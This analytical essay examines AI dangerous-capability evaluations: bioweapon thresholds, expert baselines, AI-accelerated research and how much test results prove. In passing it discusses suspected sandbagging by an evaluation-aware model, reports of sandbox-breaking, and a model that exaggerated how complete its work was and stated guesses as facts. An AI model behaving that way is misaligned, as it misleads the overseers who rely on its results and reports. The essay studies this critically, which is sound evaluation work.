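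The exercise also made the wrong comparison for the threshold. Anthropic wanted to know whether mixed teams can match world-leading specialists, but the specialists in the exercise had the same model as everyone else, and Anthropic doesn't describe them as world-leading. A better test would compare generalists who have the model with leading specialists who don't. If graders couldn't tell their submissions apart, Anthropic would have much stronger evidence that the model can replace the specialist, at least for planning.

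Anthropic also had some of its own STEM Fellows try to design a novel or enhanced agent capable of mass harm, following instructions similar to the experts'. The model did a substantial share of the design work, but raters found the resulting plans only marginally feasible, with large gaps. The fellows said the model challenged weak ideas and helped them sort good options from bad, but that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

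### Why matching top performers wasn't enough

Anthropic cites four weaknesses as its reasons for keeping Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. The first is that the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, although it reliably recombined and extended published work. It also tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it, so many users would get similar designs.

The second is poor strategic judgement. The model builds on whatever the user proposes, so weak questions lead to weak answers. Its plans are optimistic, it reassures users about real obstacles until they object, and it misses how mistakes add up over a long programme. This seems to conflict with the fellows' report that it pushed back on weak ideas. Differences between users may explain this, since Anthropic found that people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

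The other two weaknesses make Mythos 5.1 harder to trust. It almost never invents a citation, but it sometimes misstates what a real paper found. The confidence it shows in its technical estimates also doesn't match how likely they are to be right. Reviewers found that some of its figures were guesses, and that it made errors of roughly a factor of ten when scaling up quantities.

A few guesses among many sound figures can leave a generalist dependent on a specialist. If a model writes a plan with 40 technical figures, 36 of them sound and four guessed, all stated in the same tone, a leading specialist will question the four. A generalist has to check all 40 or trust all 40, and may not know how to check them. Novices in the laboratory had the same difficulty with known weapons. With novel weapons, even people with doctorates have it, because they can't recognise a bad number outside their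 own field.

None of these weaknesses could have shown up in the RNA task, because Dyno supplies the question, the data and the measure of success, and the work takes a couple of hours. Someone trying to make something new has to choose the question, decide which evidence to believe, and notice months into the work that the plan is failing. If Dyno made its task so hard that none of its 57 participants could do well, evaluators would learn more about how models predict RNA scores, but not about whether a model can choose a problem worth solving.

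That counts against treating a harder narrow test as a better test for CB-2. Such tests can still be useful, because enough skill at one narrow task can reduce the need for judgement. Leading specialists are valuable partly because they have a sense of which few designs are worth trying. If a model could accurately predict how any design would behave, its user could screen a million candidates and would need much less of that sense. Similarly, in structural biology, programs now predict protein shapes that used to take a skilled laboratory months to work out.

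A model could weaken the barrier behind CB-2 in two ways. It could do everything the specialist does, which an evaluator can check by comparing it with specialists on open-ended work. Or it could predict so well that the team no longer needs most of what the specialist does. Such a model might predict far better than any human and still plan poorly. Only this second possibility calls for a test that experts can't pass. Dyno's tasks are a start on such a test, but nobody has said how good at prediction a model would have to be before judgement stopped mattering. Until someone estimates that, a threshold based on the best of 57 people is convenient but has no particular connection to the threat.

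### How much the finding can bear

Anthropic treats its automated tests as necessary but not sufficient, so the decision for Mythos 5.1 depended mostly on the judgement of a small number of people. That is weak evidence for ruling out a capability. If one chemist in five would rate a model world-leading, about half of all three-chemist panels would include no one who gave it that rating. Anthropic could reduce this risk by recruiting more raters, but few people know enough to recognise a world-leading insight, and the threat model depends on that same scarcity.

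The raters also worked mostly with an earlier version of the model, from which Anthropic had removed the safety training. This version still sometimes refused harmful biology tasks or underperformed on them, and Anthropic suspects that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model and stands by its conclusion, but says that the difference between the versions modestly lowers its confidence.

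The model also had a small computing budget for the RNA task, with two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 for a million output tokens from the newer Mythos 5.2, far less than three hours of a specialist's time would cost. A well-resourced team could spend thousands of times as much.

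Anthropic ran a second version of the task that gives some idea of what a bigger budget might do. Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours and two million tokens, and could read eight reports from earlier attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, with their scores. It improved on every measure, but the effects of the extra time and the old reports can't be separated. Anthropic doesn't compare this version with people because the human participants never saw earlier attempts. The human comparison is therefore available only for the tight-budget version, whose result is further from what a determined team could get.

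Dyno graded its tasks and Frontier Design Group ran the tabletop exercise, but Anthropic itself judged that the evidence adds up to "below CB-2". Anthropic's system card also reports separate external testing for automated research, including by METR, but no equivalent for chemical and biological weapons. An outside assessor could provide a real check without repeating every exercise, by reading the raters' full comments, which Anthropic can't safely publish, and saying whether the conclusion follows from them.

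Anthropic found that its next two models didn't cross CB-2 either. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic says that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and hadn't improved on several of the disqualifying weaknesses. Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

The tabletop work for Mythos 5.2 was larger. Sixteen participants worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 on one about rare-earth elements. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the bacteriophage participants and 14 of the rare-earth participants thought the task impossible in 16 hours without the model. But a team of bacteriophage experts wrote the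 highest-rated report, and no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

In these results, the model saves people more and more time, but its plans remain poor. Doing fifteen working days of work in 16 hours is a large saving, and it is among the gains in speed and scale that expert-level tests can measure. But Anthropic found that the model cited papers with little relevance to the problem and overestimated how new a minor variation was. The low feasibility score may be partly due to the conditions of the exercise, because teams reported significant problems with the software around the model and 16 hours is short for a research plan.

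The commentary agrees with the decision on CB-2 but criticizes Anthropic for not saying what result would have changed it. The criticism is fair, because "no report above 3 out of 10" is reassuring only if someone decided beforehand what score, such as 5 or 7, would be alarming. Otherwise each new model can be a little better than the last, and each decision can look reasonable next to the previous one, without the company ever reaching a result it had agreed to act on.

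### OpenAI's tests of new ideas

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, published in November 2026, includes several tests aimed at the abilities that Anthropic found missing. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of these tests, and none of the descriptions mentions a human baseline.

In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and hadn't yet shared them publicly. The answers come from the experiments, so the test doesn't need an expert who knows them. A model that could predict results better than any biologist would get a higher score, so Bio-Probe is one of the few tests in this field that could detect ability above expert level.

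With 21 results, however, it can detect only large differences. If a model called 15 of them correctly, or 71%, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 86%. To distinguish a model that is right 80% of the time from specialists who are right 70% of the time, evaluators would need roughly 290 experiments for each, or somewhat fewer if both judged the same ones. OpenAI could easily add a human baseline in future rounds by asking the academics, and a few colleagues in the same field, to write down their probabilities before the experiments begin.

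EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent new methods for computational biology, for problems such as how enzymes work or how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores each method once for how accurately it predicts results that the model hasn't seen and once for how new the approach is. Both scores are needed because a new method may be worthless and an accurate one may be a copy. Only the accuracy score can measure ability beyond what experts know, because grading novelty requires someone who knows the existing methods to decide whether a change is big enough to count.

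OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that is hard to predict, and that EUREKA-Bench is a useful proxy for that creativity. The link is plausible but loose, because inventing a way to cause harm, unlike inventing a way to predict protein stability, also involves judging what would work outside a computer. Mythos 5.1 did well when it could check its answers against data and badly when it had no way to check them, and EUREKA-Bench mostly tests work that can be checked.

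The third test, by the company Sequitur Research, simulates laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to change the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its results, a project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It planned the experiment, operated simulated instruments, recovered from mistakes and interpreted the data with no help after the start. The simulation assumed a well-equipped, advanced facility. OpenAI says it has no indicative threshold yet for a concerning result.

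This test suits the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold about completing the full cycle for a threat without human intervention. Competent laboratory staff routinely make changes of this kind to harmless organisms, so a model can do well without outperforming them, but it has to get through weeks of ordinary steps alone. An obvious human baseline would be a trained biologist working in the same simulation. Comparing the two would also show how much of the difficulty comes from the biology and how much from the simulator.

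OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, would come up with non-public information about existing and novel threats. They used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge looking for dangerous ideas. The experts judged the model weak at this and found that it struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

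This is useful evidence because it comes from people at the top of their field, and it agrees with what Anthropic's reviewers found in a different company's models. But OpenAI's threshold for novel threats specifies an expert user. An expert would ask pointed questions, reject the first answer and bring their own ideas, and Anthropic's fellows reported that such prompting made their model useful. Minimal prompts test whether a beginner could stumble on something dangerous, so weak answers to them don't show what an expert could get from the same model in a month.

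| Test or exercise | What decides the score | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RNA prediction and design (Anthropic) | Laboratory measurements | 57 specialists |
| Virus-shell prediction (Anthropic) | Laboratory measurements | None; the mark is a software model |
| Ratings of help with scenarios (Anthropic) | Specialists' opinion, 0 to 4 | Built into the scale, up to "world-leading expert" |
| Crop disease tabletop (Anthropic) | Independent expert graders | Specialist teams, who also had the model |
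| Bio-Probe (Turner) | Unpublished experiments | None described |
| EUREKA-Bench (Turner) | Held-out data, plus a grade for novelty | None described |
| Simulated laboratory project (Turner) | Performance in the simulation | None described |
| Threat ideas from minimal prompts (Turner) | Opinion of two leading experts | None described |

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet the High threshold in biology and chemistry, and didn't place either at Critical. According to the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, scores fell slightly on the biology tests for the High threshold and rose slightly overall on those for the Critical threshold. Two outside evaluators reported different results. Sequitur found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. OpenAI says it is starting to prepare for a model that crosses the Critical threshold in biology by working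 through four representative scenarios in detail.

The commentary suggests that the model may have noticed it was being tested and held back (sandbagging). This is a reasonable suspicion but unproven. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. But a model that held back on dangerous biology in general would be unlikely to improve a great deal on Sequitur's test, and small tests of different skills would be expected to give mixed results anyway.

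Sandbagging matters most for tests of new ideas. Evaluators have a reason to look closer when a model fails a calculation it got right last month, but when it offers no new idea, they have nothing to compare the failure with and can't tell whether it is withholding one. Anthropic has a similar problem. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models more often said they suspected an evaluation than any other recent Claude model did. Both companies think their models fall short on novel weapons mainly because the models seem weak at new ideas, which is also the finding that sandbagging could most easily fake.

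### Viruses that a model designed

Some biologists think AI has already surpassed human designers in one part of this field. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they used AI models trained on DNA to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, with a small, well-studied virus as the template. They built roughly 300 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses can't infect people, and the team excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data.

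Jef Boeke, a geneticist at NYU Langone Health who wasn't involved in the work, told MIT Technology Review that it was an impressive first step towards AI-designed life. Some of the designs surprised him, with new genes and genes in different arrangements. Craig Venter, who led the team that made the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome, was less impressed. He thought the method looked like a faster version of the trial and error that biologists already use.

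The difficulty of the task is a good argument for Boeke's side. Genes overlap in such a small virus, and a change that helps one can break another, so a person who tried to rewrite the whole genome by reasoning about it would probably fail. If no specialist could have written those 16 genomes that way, then the models did something above expert level in the sense used here.

Under Venter's comparison, the human alternative is what biologists usually do, which is to make many variants of a virus, let them compete and keep the winners. They seldom design a virus on paper. Their usual method has produced working viruses with new properties for decades, and next to it, the models' 16 successes in about 300 attempts look like a better source of variants for an old procedure. People also chose the template, trained the models further on related viruses, set the criteria for picking designs and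 did all the laboratory work.

The results fit both views because the team had no human comparison group. Adding one would be fairly easy, since the viruses are harmless to people and a laboratory can see whether a design grows. Bacteriophage specialists could use any method except the AI models, with the same template and budget for 300 attempts. The comparison would cover how many of their viruses worked and how different these were from anything in nature. Venter's description would be about right if the specialists got similar results, and Boeke's would be if they got 16 viruses that were all close relatives of the template.

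Even a clear win for the models would not alone be much evidence about CB-2. The DNA models propose sequences, but can't choose a goal or plan a programme. They are an extreme case of a narrow skill that might one day make a specialist's judgement less necessary, but the Arc Institute's highly expert team still had to supply that judgement. A general model that uses such tools for people who lack this judgement is more worrying. SecureBio has begun to test this with its ABLE evaluation, in which a general model carries out a protein design workflow using specialised biological software. When SecureBio tried it on a pre-release model in April 2026, the model did well, but the results were less conclusive than those of the knowledge tests, on which it had outscored the experts.

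## Does automated AI research call for tests that experts cannot pass?

Evaluators can usually test AI research ideas safely, unlike novel weapon designs, because the experiments run on a computer and end in a measurement. They could therefore set research tasks well beyond what any expert can do, and score them without an expert who knows the answer. It is less clear that such tasks would give the best warning of the danger.

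The threat is that AI systems speed up AI development until people can no longer check one model properly before the next arrives. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two ways this could go badly. If people stay in control of the systems, sudden progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries. If the systems have dangerous goals of their own, they could cause catastrophic harm.

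Much oversight work can't be hurried. At OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, a new generation of models would arrive every four weeks, compared with about every twenty weeks in 2024. At the 2024 pace, an eight-week laboratory trial like Active Site's would end well before the next generation appeared, but at the faster pace two more generations would arrive during the trial. Some people inside the companies also worry about the pace. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in September, as the company published figures on how its agents were accelerating its research.

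### Many copies or better ideas

AI could speed up research because a company runs thousands of copies of a model that works like a good researcher, only faster, or because a model has better ideas than any researcher alive. An expert-level test is enough to detect the first kind of model, which would pass it. The second kind would also get full marks, so only a test that experts fail would distinguish the two.

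*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a well-known example of a threat from copies. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. Despite the name, the system's code only has to be as good as the best coder's, though no human could match its speed or the number of copies. A coder also carries out other people's plans, so a system could fit the definition and have poor judgement about what to try next.

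### How fast research can run without better ideas

Suppose AI takes over a share s of the research work and does it k times faster than people, who carry on with the rest at their usual speed. Research then takes (1 − s) + s/k of the time it used to, so it runs this many times faster:

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

AI could make research two or five times as fast without doing any task better than an expert would. If AI does 60% of the work six times faster, its part shrinks to 10% of the original time and people's part stays at 40%, so research runs twice as fast. If AI does 90% of the work nine times faster, its part and people's part each take 10% of the original time, so research runs five times as fast. A doubling is roughly what Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires, and five times is the speed in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

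| Share of the work AI does | AI six times faster | AI nine times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 60% | 2 times | 2.1 times | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 3 times | 3.5 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 4 times | 5 times | 10 times |

However fast the AI is, it can't double the pace of research unless it takes over at least half of the work, or reach five times the pace unless it takes over at least 80%. Once a model codes much faster than people do, further gains in coding speed achieve little. Taking over the work that people still do themselves would matter more. People mostly do that work because models do it worse, and a test that competent researchers pass would show when that changes.

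The same arithmetic explains an objection METR raised in May. Its review of the February risk report found that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated (METR, 2026). A model that can't do 40% of a researcher's job can't replace the researcher, but in the first example it doubles the pace of research. Evidence that a model is far from replacing researchers is therefore weak evidence that research isn't speeding up.

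The formula leaves out the way people reorganise their work. When coding takes almost no time, researchers can try ideas that weren't worth a week of programming before, so the gain may be larger than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that people can do the remaining work without delay, which is often false in AI research because experiments need time on expensive chips.

### When computing power is the limit

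If a project spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments to finish, and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project runs only 2.5 times faster. Adding copies of the model doesn't help, since their experiments would wait in the same queue for chips.

If computing power is scarce, better ideas would be more valuable than extra copies of a model. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 large experiments a quarter, and one in ten leads to an improvement when good researchers choose them. Thousands of copies of a model that matches those researchers would propose far more experiments, but the company could still run only 100 and would get about ten improvements. A model whose choices succeed three times in ten would get about 30. The copies could narrow the difference by screening ideas in small trials, where such trials predict full-size results. Where they don't, the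 danger would come from judgement better than the best people's, and evaluators would need a test that the best people can't pass.

There is some evidence that computing power already limits research. OpenAI calls it a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August the company restricted work on its Astra models to more secure environments, and the following week the chips allocated to that class of model fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers raised the allocation to other models by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. They evidently had other experiments waiting, since a shortage of ideas would have left many of the chips idle.

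But a scarce resource doesn't necessarily stop progress from accelerating. METR studied Anthropic's research and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published version, as the blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

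### What Anthropic did when its tasks saturated

Anthropic used to test its models on automated AI research tasks and compare the scores with human baselines. By September 2026, recent models had exceeded the highest human baselines on many of these tasks. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the results are no longer a significant part of its decisions and that it did not run the tasks on this model. It did not replace them with a harder set of the same kind.

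Instead, Anthropic asked two questions, and a yes to either would mean that it had crossed its threshold. The first was whether its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The second was whether AI progress had accelerated dramatically, for reasons that probably relate to automation. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

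To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its staff, Anthropic relied mostly on what they observed while using the model every day before its release. They found that it was not close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The model often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was, left important claims unverified, ignored key instructions, and kept repeating actions that weren't working. A competent junior researcher would avoid most of these mistakes, so tasks that defeat the best researchers would be an indirect way to detect them.

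Daily use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but it is hard to turn into evidence that others can weigh. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's finding in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. If one in ten staff had thought the model was already good enough, a sample of 16 would have had about an 18% chance of including none of them. METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more finely graded answers.

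In CoBench, a newer task-based test from Anthropic, the model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from a past date, and has to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score at least 85%. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%.

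CoBench is a rule-out test at expert level, since engineers solved every problem in it, and in 2026 it still had plenty of room above the models' scores. Its weak point is the 85% mark, which is Anthropic's own estimate. The company doesn't report how its engineers would score with only the same snapshot and a limited budget. They might get 70% if some of the causes they found depended on a later conversation or experiment. A model that scored 70% could then be as good as the engineers and still appear safely below the mark. Anthropic could settle this by giving some of the problems to engineers who hadn't worked on them.

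The scores also don't closely match the staff's impressions. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations for the same token budget.

### Where models still fall short of experts

METR tested Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release and drew on Anthropic's benchmark scores and an interview with a researcher there. One of its tasks was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with tighter limits. The speedrun is a competition to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better on the task than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. METR called this consistent with an above-trend rise in specific research abilities, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the models on similar tasks.

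The model stayed below expert level on two other tests, which needed the most judgement of any in METR's set. Sunlight required it to carry out open-ended research and write a report, and the other test required it to reason about conceptual arguments. METR's explanation is that models are especially strong when a task has a clear, continuous measure of success and plenty of feedback. Real AI research gives less feedback and costs more, and the researcher has to predict what will work and find a way to check it. METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

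So in September, evaluators learned most about the remaining gap from tests that experts can do well. A harder speedrun would have taught them more about a skill the model already had in abundance. Evaluators need a judgement test above expert level only once models match experts on the existing ones, and such a test takes time to build. Anthropic's models passed that point on its automated tasks before the company had comparable replacements.

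### From "not yet" to a doubled pace

To measure the pace of progress, Anthropic combines many benchmark scores into one number per model, using its own version of an index from Epoch AI. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, with heavily overlapping uncertainty intervals. In September, Anthropic interpreted these scores as showing that Claude Mythos Preview had raised the trend once, in April, without making it steeper afterwards. From this and other measures, most of them confidential, Anthropic concluded that AI had not yet doubled the pace of progress.

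The company was less confident in this view than before, citing the saturation of its most concrete tasks and some early signs of acceleration. It added that its indicators would be slow to reflect a very recent change. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to the August risk report, Claude wrote a large majority of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, which made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

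The estimates then rose quickly. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and a later card for a Haiku model put it at about 1.7, according to thezvi. On 5 November, METR published the results of its 11-week study. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

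Much of the difference from September arises because METR counted models that Anthropic had built but not released. thezvi notes that the public models alone still fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate since, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Outsiders had only a hint of this in the summer, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a model more capable than Mythos 5. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index but 12.5 percentage points ahead on CoBench. An average over many general benchmarks can hide a large gain in the kind of work that speeds up research.

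The threshold also applies to acceleration caused by AI, and METR attributes only "a majority" of the acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.5 times if AI caused just over half of the increase, and to 1.9 times if AI caused all of it. The baselines also differ, because METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's wording refers to progress from 2018 to 2024. If progress was already faster in METR's baseline period than in Anthropic's, doubling that pace would more than satisfy Anthropic's wording.

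Unsurprisingly, informed people disagreed. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold had "already been crossed", based on her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That was almost seven weeks before Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it.

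Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how Anthropic changed its position. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that the model doesn't meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In an investor filing the next day, it said that the company does meet the threshold, because of what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

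| Date in 2026 | Conclusion about AI research at Anthropic | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| February | The model is far from automating research, and the risk is very low | Anthropic |
| August | Research is significantly faster, but not twice as fast | The Next Web |
| 1 September | AI has not caused a sustained doubling | Anthropic |
| Late September | Research is at least 1.5 times as fast | thezvi |
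| 5 November | Index scores are growing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | The Indian Express |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, with uncertainty | Zinner |
| 10 November | Anthropic meets the threshold, judging by expected future models | Zinner |

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is its term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

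An intern in this sense is below expert level in the most important respect, because somebody else defines the task. OpenAI's data on how its researchers use agents fit this definition. Between January and August, agents took on more of every kind of research work, mostly writing code but increasingly also monitoring runs and giving technical help. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. Ramez Naam's calculation that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes supports the same conclusion.

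By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* comments that this shows how much work OpenAI is handing to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Agent-workdays measure running time, which includes agents that fail, repeat each other's work or wait for something to finish.

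Agents are still expensive enough that a company has to consider the cost of running more copies. The median OpenAI researcher uses more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices.

OpenAI says that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments, but that the overall pace of research probably won't increase as much. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The formula gives the same result. When AI does 60% of the work six times faster, the tasks left to people grow from 40% of the total time to 80%. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.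 OpenAI gives no overall speedup figure to compare with Anthropic's 1.9.

### A late measurement against a narrow test

The great advantage of measuring speed-up is that it reflects everything that affects the pace of research, including how well models choose problems and whether the company has enough chips, so evaluators don't have to guess which skills matter.

Its main weakness is delay. thezvi treats 1.5 points on Anthropic's index as about a month of progress, which is 18 points a year. Suppose this is double an older pace of nine points a year. After three months, the newest model would be only about two points above the old trend, while the uncertainty interval around Mythos 5.1's score is almost 11 points wide. Comparing several models narrows the uncertainty, but a company would probably need most of a year to be confident that its pace had doubled. By then it would have made as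 much progress as it used to make in about two years.

Anthropic's decision of 10 November avoids the delay by relying on a forecast. That makes the threshold useful as a warning but gives outsiders less to check, because the decision did not rest on a test score that could have come out differently. A company that expected slower progress could use the same method to conclude that it was below the threshold.

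The other weakness is that the evidence belongs to the developer. METR had unusual access to internal data and staff, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he says that publishing what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. That is a good reason for redacting the evidence, and it will apply to any useful measurement of this kind.

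Staff surveys don't fill the gap. People who used Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the index suggests that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. Both could be true, because in the formula a twelvefold speed-up on about half of the work gives an overall speed-up of 1.9. But METR suspects that earlier staff estimates, which averaged about four times for Mythos Preview, were too high. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has reasons to look fast to investors but slow to regulators.

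Task-based tests avoid several of these problems. Outsiders can run them on a new model within days and publish the score without learning any company secrets. METR's speedrun result was a public sign of unusual progress on 1 September, two months before the estimate of 1.9. But a harder task with a clear measure of success mostly tests what models are already best at, and models can reach its top score without anyone learning whether they can choose a problem.

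The two kinds of evidence also depend on each other. An index of progress needs benchmarks that the newest models still fail, or the trend will flatten as models approach the maximum score. Some of those benchmarks will have to be too hard for experts as well. This is a modest reason to write tests above expert level, and it doesn't depend on how much ability the threat requires. The human score on such a test hardly matters, as long as successive models still get different scores.

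A test of research judgement could go above expert level and still measure a skill relevant to the threat. AI companies have records of ideas their researchers proposed and the results of testing them. An evaluator could show a model pairs of these proposals, as they stood before the experiments, and ask which one worked better. Experienced researchers who hadn't seen the results would answer the same questions. Because the answers come from experiments, as in Bio-Probe, a model could outscore every researcher. To distinguish a model that is right 70% of the time from researchers who are right 60% of the time, the evaluator would need roughly 360 pairs for each, which a large developer could probably collect from a few months of work. The experiments would have to be more recent than the model's training data.

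Past records contain only ideas that some researcher thought worth trying, so this test would not detect a model's ability to propose something nobody had considered. To test for that, a company could run the model's proposals alongside an equal number from its best researchers and compare how many lead to improvements. Most developers would be willing to run this second test because they want any improvements it finds. But a model that did well would speed up AI development during the test.

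## What is lost when the hardest test is one that experts can pass?

Once models routinely pass every expert-level test, evaluators can no longer use those tests to argue that a model is safe. They can't use them to argue that a model is dangerous either, because harmless models pass too. Harder tests help a lot in showing that a model is dangerous but only a little in showing that it is safe. Sometimes neither kind of evidence would change what a company does.

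### A model with a 20% chance of being dangerous

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it could supply what some threat model requires. They give it an expert-level rule-out test, which a share a of dangerous models would pass and a share b of the others. After a pass, the probability that the model is dangerous is

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8b)

After a fail, the formula is the same with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b.

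Suppose that 95% of dangerous models and 30% of the others would pass the test (all these numbers are invented). If 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, 10 of those fail, as do 560 of the 800 others. Only 10 of the 570 failing models are dangerous, so a fail cuts the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 2%. A pass raises it to 44%, which is a good reason to test further.

Now suppose that models improve so much at this kind of test that 99% of the dangerous ones and 95% of the others pass. Many of the others now have the knowledge the test covers but lack something else the threat requires, such as the ability to coach a beginner. A pass would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to only 21%. A fail would still lower it to about 5%, but only 42 models in 1,000 would fail, and evaluators would probably suspect that such a model had refused to answer.

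A harder test is mainly useful for confirming that a model is dangerous. If 40% of dangerous models pass it and only 2% of the others do, a pass raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 83%, but a fail lowers it only to 13%, because most dangerous models fail too. A model would have to fail five such tests, all independent of each other, before the probability fell to about 2%.

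| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level test, before saturation | 95% | 30% | 44% | 2% |
| The same test, nearly saturated | 99% | 95% | 21% | 5% |
| Harder test | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

The 83% depends on harmless models almost never passing. If 10% of them passed the harder test instead of 2%, a pass would raise the probability of danger only to 50%. Evaluators have no collection of models known to be dangerous or harmless, so they can only guess at these rates. The starting probability of 20% should also rise as models improve. If it were 50%, a model that failed the harder test would still have a 38% chance of being dangerous.

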